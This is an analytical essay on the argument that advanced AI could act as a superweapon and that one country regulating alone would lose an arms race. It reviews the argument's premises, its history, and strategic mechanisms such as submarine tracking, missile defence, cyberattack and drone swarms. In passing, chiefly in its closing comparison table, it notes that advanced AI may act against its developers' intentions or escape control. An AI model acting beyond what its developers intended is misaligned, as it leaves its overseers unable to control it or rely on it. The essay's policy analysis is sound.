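# Advanced AI as a Superweapon and the Arms-Race Argument Against Regulating Alone

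## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give a state military and economic power over its rivals. It could also cause disasters if people misuse it or its developers lose control of it, and governments can try to prevent those disasters by regulating the companies that build it. The arms-race argument against one country doing this alone is that the country would weaken itself relative to its rivals without making anyone safer, because a rival would build the dangerous system anyway. Politicians, heads of AI companies and some scholars have made versions of this argument. In the strongest version, advanced AI is a superweapon, a weapon so powerful that its sole owner could defeat or coerce any rival.

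Michael Barrett, a Canadian MP, put the argument simply when he questioned a witness at the House of Commons ethics committee, in an exchange that openparliament.ca reproduces. He asked whether, if Canada acted as gatekeeper for AI development at home and had treaties with many other countries, but Russia or China stayed out, Canada's adversaries would not be "proceeding with development in an AI arms race while we just watch and hope". He thought Canada might end up without the tools to defend itself, and asked whether it could use its own models against those of rogue states.

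Barrett wanted a defence rather than dominance. That is a more modest aim than the word "superweapon" suggests, and a country might achieve it without being first. In his example, Canada is not entirely alone, because it has many treaty partners, but they do not include the countries that worry him. Since Canada does not lead the world in AI, the "we" who would fall behind presumably means Canada and its allies, above all the United States.

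The same argument is made in Washington with more emphasis on winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks the argument, collects examples. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and a month later OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

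### The five premises

Speakers rarely spell out the steps that lead from a rival's ambition to the advice not to regulate. There are five:

1. The first state to have sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all other states if it chooses.
2. Coming second is worse than the dangers that regulation would reduce.
3. A rival will keep developing AI whatever we do.
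4. Regulation slows us enough to lose the lead.
5. States cannot agree on a joint limit, and check that the others keep to it, in time.

Some people use "sufficiently advanced" in premise 1 to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Others mean superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A decisive advantage is considerably more plausible for superintelligence than for AGI, so a speaker who switches between the two can make the premise seem closer to coming true and better supported than it is. Specialists have not settled the matter even for AGI. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance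 or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If AGI mainly spreads these capabilities, being first matters much less, because the danger comes from how many actors have them.

Premise 3 matters for two reasons. A rival could overtake us only if it carried on after we stopped. If it did carry on, it might also cause a disaster that reaches us, so our own law would remove only part of the danger.

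Premise 2 is less simple than it looks. It compares two outcomes, whereas a government that is choosing a law has to compare two changes in probability. Write *p* for the extra chance that the rival comes first because of the law, *L* for the harm of coming second, and *r* for the expected harm that the law prevents, given that the rival carries on. Leaving aside the law's ordinary costs to business, it is a mistake only if

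*p* × *L* > *r*

Premise 1 concerns the size of *L*, and premise 4 concerns the size of *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing requirement raises the chance of losing the race by one percentage point and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two. The requirement would then do more harm than good only if losing were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. So a person could believe that losing to the rival is somewhat worse than the catastrophe, accept premise 2 as written, and still favour the requirement.

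Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it, all of which he rejects. The first is that a lead won through speed will last. This is a useful addition to premise 1, since a state has to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage. The second, that rules hold back innovation, is premise 4. The third, that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure on balance, is close to premise 2. Abiri deliberately takes the argument on its own terms and sets aside whether cooperation would be preferable, so none of the three assumptions corresponds to premise 3 or premise 5. Those premises are about what other governments will do, and a critic can refute the economic case for deregulation without addressing them.

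### Two conclusions

Together, the five premises support the conclusion that a country should not regulate at all. Premises 1 to 4 support only the claim that it should not regulate alone. Premise 5 adds that joint regulation is out of reach. The argument needs this premise because, if states could agree on a limit and check it, a country could negotiate instead of racing, and a domestic law might even serve as its opening offer.

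People often draw a different conclusion from the same worry: national regulation is not enough, so governments should seek joint rules. This conclusion assumes much less. It needs a weaker form of premise 3, that a rival will carry on unless it has agreed to stop, and the claim that a rival's AI can harm us, whether by accident or in war. It doesn't require that the winner gain a decisive advantage, that coming second be worse than a disaster, or that regulation lose a country its lead. Someone who thinks that safety audits are almost no burden, and that AI will never be a superweapon, can still want both Chinese and American developers to undergo them. But the conclusion is incompatible with premise 5, at least in its confident form, because negotiation is only worth the trouble if there is enough chance of agreement.

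A government that thinks national rules are insufficient can pass a law this year while pressing for a treaty, but one that thinks regulating alone is harmful must wait for the treaty. Barrett's question raises both concerns. The gap left by a treaty without Russia and China is a reason to seek a wider treaty. The concern that gatekeeping would leave Canada without defensive tools is a reason against gatekeeping, but its strength depends on how much the rules would slow work on those tools, which is the subject of premise 4.

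### Races, dilemmas and acting alone

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each state arms because the other does. Some critics doubt that the word "race" suits AI. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, there is no finish line short of conquering a peaceful competitor, and because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up may also speed up the followers. These are real problems for the comparison to a footrace, but two states can still each build because the other does, even if neither ever reaches a finish line.

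A related term, security dilemma, describes a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, even if neither side wants conquest. Barrett's defensive models would make a fair example. A model that finds weaknesses in Canadian networks so that engineers can repair them could also find weaknesses in Russian networks, and a Russian official could not easily tell which use Canada intended. In such a situation, premise 3 can become true because people believe it. Each government carries on because it expects the other to, and each takes the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

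Unilateral regulation means binding limits or duties that a state places on its own AI developers without matching commitments from rivals. A bloc can also act unilaterally in this sense. European Union (EU) rules cover many countries but commit neither the United States nor China. The treaty in Barrett's example would be unilateral towards Russia and China no matter how many other countries signed it.

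A large market's rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign companies adopt them in order to sell there. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, doubt that it will work for AI, because they think other countries have too much at stake to let a foreign jurisdiction set the rules. Their model of competition between regulators points to a mixture of fragmentation and occasional cooperation. If they are right, a country that regulates alone cannot count on its rivals to adopt its rules.

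### What a state can regulate

Premise 4 is about speed, and rules differ enormously in how much time they take. It helps to keep three kinds of regulation apart.

Limits on development restrict what companies may build. A government might cap the computing power used to train a model, require a licence before training starts, or impose a pause. These measures are meant to slow developers down, so premise 4 is most plausible here, though a cap well above the computing power companies currently use may slow them very little.

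Duties on developers leave them free to build but require them to test models for dangerous abilities, admit outside auditors, report incidents, and protect models against theft. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires reports of serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI values such reports because a regulator cannot act on dangers it doesn't know about, but complains that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems and not for the underlying models. That criticism concerns the Act's drafting rather than the risk of losing a race. A company can file a report while its next training run continues. A duty to guard against theft may even lengthen a lead, since a rival that steals a finished model skips much of the research.

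Rules on use govern what people do with a finished system, such as in hiring or policing. They can shrink a company's market and so its income, but they need not restrict development. For example, a state could ban its police from using a model but still let its army use it.

Anyone who argues that "regulation" will let a rival win needs to say which regulation they mean. An argument against a five-year pause may not apply at all to a requirement to report incidents.

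### Early statements, 1993 to 2013

The argument began as a case against bans. Vinge (1993) wrote about machines of greater than human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He thought every advance in automation brings such a compelling competitive advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His claim was broader than today's because it applied to joint bans as well as unilateral ones. He wrote that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. He gave no example of a law that had failed in this way, and the laws he had in mind came from fiction. He did allow that people could influence how the change began, even if they could not stop it.

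By 2009 this had become a stock reply. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reports the exchange without taking a side. Several authors wanted regulation to slow AI development. Believers in a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors, answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat the regulation. Some of them pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman himself was interested in how the AI and nuclear cases differ.

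A year later, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, developed the reply into a full argument in *Accelerating AI*. He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for the "relinquishment" of technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis thought nations were unlikely to give up such technology unilaterally, because it brings military advantage. If the United States did so, it would only increase the incentive for rogue nations to develop it, and "the whole world would be the loser". He thought a global agreement would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, since there are many routes to advanced AI and research "can be done in a garage". The garage claim looks dated now that companies train the leading models in enormous data centres. He also considered the fear of uncontrollable machines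 overblown, and wanted the government to fund research into "friendly" AI through peer-reviewed grants, much as it funds medicine.

McGinnis addressed the military stakes, the persistence of rivals and the failure of treaties, and judged the dangers to be smaller than the harm of abstaining. He hardly had to argue for premise 4, because a country that abandons a technology obviously loses its lead in it. Anyone who uses the same argument against audits or incident reports has to show that these would also make a country lose its lead. I suspect much of the argument's persuasive force against light rules comes from its earlier use against bans.

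The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) allowed that governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent the creation of advanced AI, but doubted that they could do so indefinitely. He recorded the military version of the arms-race argument in a footnote, which Tomasik (2013) quotes in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. The footnote describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US military would not try to prevent AI, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. They reasoned that AI beyond the human level (Chalmers writes "AI+") would carry risks for the US government, but "the risks of Chinese AI+ (say) would be far greater". This conversation is weak evidence about what a government would do, but it shows that premise 2 depends on the danger varying with the owner. That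 is plausible when the danger is conquest or coercion. It is much less plausible for a system that nobody can control, which would be about as dangerous to Americans whether the US or China owned it.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) built on this difference. An accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one state, so each state has reason to take risks that are collectively harmful. They accepted that a lead of a few months might bring overwhelming military power, yet concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They also concluded that AI would be harder to control, because inspectors would have to monitor researchers and computers throughout each country.

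Tomasik likewise granted premise 1 in about its strongest form, writing that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world. He used it to argue for stronger international institutions and better ways to check compliance. He and McGinnis largely agreed on the stakes but disagreed about premise 5, and Tomasik quoted McGinnis's pessimism about treaties without claiming to have an answer to it. When Tomasik posted a version of the essay on a web forum as *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, James Miller replied with scenes from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president considers proposing that the United States and China monitor each other's AI programmes. He drops the idea when he realises that each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch, and orders his generals to proceed quickly.

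## How advanced AI could give one state a decisive military advantage

Premise 1, that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI could dominate all others, owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the book among works arguing that the first state or private group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. This claim doesn't specify how they would do it. An AI model is a computer program, and it would need a great deal of other equipment to sink a submarine or occupy a province.

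*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superweapon. A weapon that gave a state "subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A weapon that gave a state a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to that state's will. The paper suggests this could come from ways of finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or from a shield that stops every missile. It also allows for weapons nobody has thought of yet.

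The difference between the levels comes from second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon illustrates its value with North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the US population and a minuscule economy. Yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, can neither safely invade it nor make it stop its weapons programme. Subnuclear dominance might well be decisive against a state that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector, but against the United States, Russia or China, premise 1 requires the strategic monopoly.

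### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest versions of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war, even though Iraq had had ample time to dig in. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

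He thinks superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If military technology advanced ten years per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would give a state about the same advantage as the coalition's lead over Iraq. If AI improved especially fast, a lead of months might be enough.

The comparison with the Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can defeat a large conventional army, but much weaker evidence that it can secure domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition fought only to liberate Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The coalition's lead was also in equipment that had already been built and that soldiers had trained with, whereas a two-year lead in AI would at first be a lead in designs. Jim Mitre of RAND made a related point in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial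 General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He listed the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon" as the first problem, but added that, historically, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first.

Besides citing Iraq, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Whether he is right depends on the particular mechanisms of such an attack.

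### Faster weapons research

AI that speeds up weapons research would strengthen all the other mechanisms. Hendrycks and colleagues think this separates superintelligence from an ordinary new weapon, because its owner could also develop every later weapon faster. For this to produce a decisive advantage, AI would first have to take over most of the work of scientists and engineers. Factories would then have to build what it designed, and armed forces would have to learn to use it, before the rival copied or countered the designs.

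*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a detailed account of how AI might create such an advantage without inventing anything miraculous. It argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because it costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. The relevant measure is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to neutralise each additional weapon the other side fields. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would need to spend only a tenth as much as the attacker.

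That example needs the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring his interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. This would still be an enormous change, and a leader with a much larger economy might outspend its rival, but the interceptor would not be cheaper than the missile.

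Even a tenfold cut in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. He examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the products, including welding, assembly and materials. If AI eliminated all the costs except those of production and launch, total costs would fall to roughly a third to a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production would also have to become far cheaper. Pimpale does expect some of this, because the price of a component often includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

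Fearon's doubts are about what happens after the weapon is designed. An AI system might have brilliant ideas about drone swarms, but people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and reorganise military units around the new weapon, and they would disagree about much of it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories too, and that economic growth might reach tens of per cent a year. Unlike Pimpale's, his version of the argument therefore depends on a revolution in robotics as well as in software.

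### Finding missile submarines

Submarines are generally the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles.

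AI might help find submarines because each one gives off several faint signs. It makes a little noise, its steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement may leave a slight wake that radar satellites can pick up. Each sign is easy to miss among background signals, but a model that combined data from thousands of sensors might recognise the pattern. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that send pulses of light into the sea, which he thinks could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow each one. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would need to know where every submarine was at the same moment and have a weapon close enough to each.

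Specialists disagree about how near this is. Gottemoeller's *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles, so that states could no longer be sure of retaliating. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) describes the same danger but adds that new technologies may also help arsenals survive, through better deception, communications and warning. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* is more sceptical. It examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, offers a real but incremental improvement in detection. This conflicts with Pimpale's hopes for satellites, though Sanchez considers the near term and Pimpale the 2030s.

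The submarine's owner can respond too, by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that technologies that could threaten missile submarines can also protect them, for example by detecting the vessels sent to follow them. Winter-Levy reports Stefanick's view that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Fearon passes on a more eccentric suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

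Forecasts like Stefanick's are less reliable if AI packs decades of research into a few years. Submarines have also been temporarily vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy judges that the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

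### How many submarines must survive

To illustrate how reliable such an attack would have to be, suppose that a hypothetical state has ten missile submarines at sea and a rival attacks them all at once. Winter-Levy says that a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and that a single survivor would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory, so suppose also that one survivor is enough to deter. If the attacker finds and destroys each submarine with probability *d*, independently of the others, it destroys all ten with probability *d*¹⁰.

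| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that none of the ten survives | Chance that at most one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 95% | 60% | 91% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A navy with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would be extraordinarily capable, but it would still face roughly two chances in three of retaliation. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need 99.9 per cent reliability against each. Because that figure covers finding, tracking, reaching and sinking the submarine, detection alone would have to be even more reliable.

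The last column shows how missile defence could help the attacker. If the attacker could stop everything launched by one surviving submarine, it could miss one submarine and would need only about 98.5 per cent reliability against each to have the same 99 per cent confidence. But a defence that stopped each of that submarine's 200 warheads with 99 per cent probability, again independently, would let at least one through 87 per cent of the time.

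The weakest assumption here is that the outcome for each submarine is independent of the others, and it can understate the attacker's chances. If a new sensor worked against either every submarine or none, a 90 per cent chance that it worked would mean a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten, rather than 35 per cent. But if it failed, all ten would survive, with up to 2,000 warheads between them. The attacker could practise following submarines in peacetime but could not rehearse sinking them all.

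### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The case for AI is stronger here than at sea. Winter-Levy describes finding the trucks as a classic problem of recognising patterns in a large dataset. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a model would have plenty of pictures to learn from.

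In most of the public modelling, the attacker bombards the whole area in which a mobile launcher might be, so AI wouldn't have to find the launcher's exact location. If AI shrinks that area, the attacker needs fewer warheads for each launcher and can strike more launchers at once.

Many of the countermeasures are cheap. The owner can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, drive faster or use tunnels. Traditionally it could also wait for darkness or cloud, but Pimpale points out that a large constellation of radar satellites would see through both. Sufficiently convincing decoys would still work against radar, and the owner doesn't need advanced AI to make them.

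The United States, Britain and France have no such launchers. Better methods of finding them would therefore help an American strike on China or Russia, but not a Chinese strike on the United States, whose hardest targets are submarines in the open ocean. This part of the case doesn't support American warnings about the danger of coming second.

### Missile defence

A state with a good enough missile defence could leave some enemy weapons intact and shoot down any missiles the enemy fired. According to Lalwani, such a defence has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could improve the predictions, distinguish warheads from decoys and perhaps help to design lighter interceptors. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each opposing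 missile. Pimpale prefers tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit. The United States dropped that idea because of its cost but has now revived it in its Golden Dome programme.

Aschenbrenner also mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which he says Israel and its allies intercepted. But defending a small country against conventional weapons is much easier than defending a large one against nuclear weapons, and a 1 per cent failure rate is tolerable when the weapons are conventional. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

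A state trying to retaliate can add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight. It could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data from which the defender's AI learns. Fearon suggests that a state facing a perfect missile defence might instead smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's concern about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. A world in which states relied on smuggled bombs would be much more dangerous than the present one, but these options would make it very hard to turn even an excellent missile defence into a strategic monopoly.

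### Cyberattack at scale

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Such a model could look for unknown flaws across thousands of systems simultaneously, break in, stay hidden, and then disable them all at once. Mitre spoke of a "splendid first cyber strike", meaning one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate by cyberattack. That would be easier than preventing nuclear retaliation.

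The current evidence for the superweapon case is strongest in cyberattacks. In April and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated 32-step network attack. Such a simulation is more informative than a set of separate puzzles because an intruder has to use what it gained at one step to take the next. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top level of its safety framework. Pimpale thinks the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities could help an attacker confuse or delay a rival's early-warning system, though he considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack such a system outright.

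These developments make serious damage to civilian infrastructure or poorly protected military networks considerably more plausible. Disarming a nuclear power is a different task from attacking a test range, which has a known design and a defined goal, and which a model can attempt repeatedly. An attacker who practised on a rival's real nuclear command network would risk the rival mistaking the exercise for the start of a war, so the attacker would have to build a replica from whatever its spies could learn. OpenAI's designation is a judgement about how dangerous a model could be and does not measure its performance against nuclear forces.

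Nuclear command systems are also unusually resilient. Lalwani says that the American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and that some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Even cutting every connection might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if the leadership was dead. Fearon would add stricter air-gapping (physically disconnecting systems from outside networks) and printed tables of random codes. He also notes that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim repaired its systems.

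A cyberattack could still contribute to a disarming strike by delaying the defender's response. For example, launchers would be easier to find if the order to disperse them came an hour late. Winter-Levy calls cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, but also the most uncertain, partly because defenders will use AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit.

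### Massed autonomous forces

The war in Ukraine has shown how much damage cheap drones can do in large numbers. In the opinion article *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) reports that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Some of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to present them favourably, but the scale is clearly very large.

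When each drone needs a human pilot and a radio link, an army can coordinate only a limited number, and the enemy can jam the link. With AI, a drone could navigate and recognise targets without either. An AI system could then direct hundreds of thousands of drones in a day, which no human headquarters could manage. Ferguson concludes that the technology will favour great powers over small ones, provided that the great powers have the factories, the combat data to train the models and a military willing to change.

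The capacity to build drones may matter more than the quality of the AI. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones this year, presumably including civilian ones, while the US Defense Department's plan aims for 300,000 military drones by 2027. A country with the best AI model could still lose because it couldn't build enough drones, which counts against the claim that the leader in AI will automatically become the leader in military power.

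The main countermeasure is the other side's drones. Ferguson describes a strip of about 20 miles along the Ukrainian front where soldiers often survive for only minutes. Russia can no longer advance across it, which he blames on Russian incompetence. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders more generally, because attacking soldiers have to cross open ground, exposed to improved surveillance and firepower. He accepts that the first army to exploit AI might seize some territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he doesn't think this would be comparable to the nuclear revolution.

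Drones could also threaten nuclear forces directly. Aschenbrenner proposes that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its weapons. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them, which makes the idea less fanciful than it sounds. Fearon mentions that attack to show how a weaker state might deliver a nuclear device. It also supports the view that an attacker could use drones to disable nuclear forces, because the drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Submarines at sea are far less exposed to this method.

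### Fearon's objection, and the time to respond

Fearon's objection extends to superintelligence, which he deliberately includes in what he calls AGI. He argues that some military problems would remain even for a system vastly cleverer than people. Some are hard because information is missing. If a general chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not know the choice in advance. Others are hard because they are complex. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and since nobody can test the whole operation, nobody can reliably estimate its chance of success. Here he draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible in practice for any computer, and that the defender can keep making the problem harder by adding decoys.

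He also replies to people who answer each countermeasure by imagining a still more powerful AI. If superintelligence can do anything physics permits, including controlling the minds of enemy leaders, then no defence will work. But then racing to build it makes little sense either, because no institution, including one's own government, could be trusted with such power. This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't address the wide range of capabilities between present technology and mind control.

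Pimpale grants that a lagging state could add silos, submarines and launchers, but argues that it would have to keep doing so against an opponent whose costs were falling, and might eventually be unable to afford it. A Lawfare article replying to Aschenbrenner suggests why this could take a long time. Nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them can work with 1950s technology, so a state doesn't need advanced AI to maintain a deterrent.

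The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI could produce an advantage. Lalwani concedes that very rapid progress in AI could change the calculation about deterrence. But such progress would help some mechanisms much more than others. Thousands of satellites, orbital interceptors and underwater drones take years to build and launch, even if AI designs them in a week, and a rival can watch many of them being launched. Software can improve almost overnight, so a sudden advantage would most likely come from cyberattack or from better analysis of data that existing sensors collect. A rival might be able to respond quickly to either, by disconnecting networks or moving its launchers, but it might not know that anything had changed.

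The leading state would then have to act on its advantage. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the expected deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral inhibition against it, though the president would be no more certain of the weapons' locations.

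The leader could also use its advantage to make threats without attacking, and Pimpale expects this leverage to be enormous. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can still win if it cares more about the outcome. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to take away the rival's ability to raise that risk, and the rival would have to believe it had lost that ability. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. A government that expected to lose its deterrent soon might also decide to fight while it still had one.

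## How AI differs from a weapon

In the argument against regulating alone, advanced AI is something that a state builds, owns and can use against its enemies. Nuclear weapons, the usual comparison, fit that description well, but AI fits only parts of it. These differences affect what a government would lose by regulating.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies, for paying customers |
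| Civilian value | Almost none for the warhead itself | Very large, and often from the same model |
| Counting | Rivals can count silos, bombers and submarines | Rivals can estimate chips and data centres, but not abilities |
| Theft | A thief with the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium | A thief with the file has the model, but needs chips to run it |
| From owning to using | A few working warheads can deter | People and organisations have to learn to use it well |
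| Obedience | Explodes when people set it off, or by accident | May act in ways its developers did not intend |

### Builders, rivals and thieves

*AI and Arms Races*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says that the leading AI companies want profit and are not building weapons. It treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. But AI is far from fully separate from military work. Lawfare reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various military systems.

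People who make the superweapon argument tend to overlook private ownership. If an American company built the first superintelligence, the US government would need a contract, a law or an order to use it. Regulation is one way for the government to gain that control. In 1946, when the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, Congress gave a federal commission a near-total monopoly over nuclear materials. Few people would now say that the United States would have been safer if private firms could enrich uranium without a licence. So if AI is like a nuclear weapon, the precedent favours more domestic control. The precedent has limits, because the government was paying for the bomb and could control the work without slowing it, whereas an AI company that has to wait for a licence may well slow down.

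The commercial motive strengthens premise 3 of the arms-race argument, that a rival will carry on regardless. Chinese companies would have reason to keep improving AI for their customers even if Beijing stopped fearing the United States and lost interest in AI's military uses. A broad limit would also sacrifice civilian benefits, and a government would struggle to restrict only the dangerous part of the technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House and RAND volume, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses.

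A government would also struggle to tell who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, and they warn that two governments could go to war with each expecting to win. CEPA complains that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter strategically, that people can support any story by choosing carefully among them. CEPA itself reads the results as mixed but pointing to an American lead. This uncertainty is a problem for premise 4, that regulation slows a country enough to lose its lead. A government that can't measure its lead will find it hard to know whether a law has shortened it, and so will the law's opponents.

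A stolen AI model can also be put to use more quickly than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies stole much of the design of the first American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. A copy of a trained AI model works as well as the original wherever there are enough chips to run it. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite therefore think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

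### AI as a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the whole economy and keeps improving for decades. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the national advantage from such technologies goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, even if another country invented them or dominates the newest industry.

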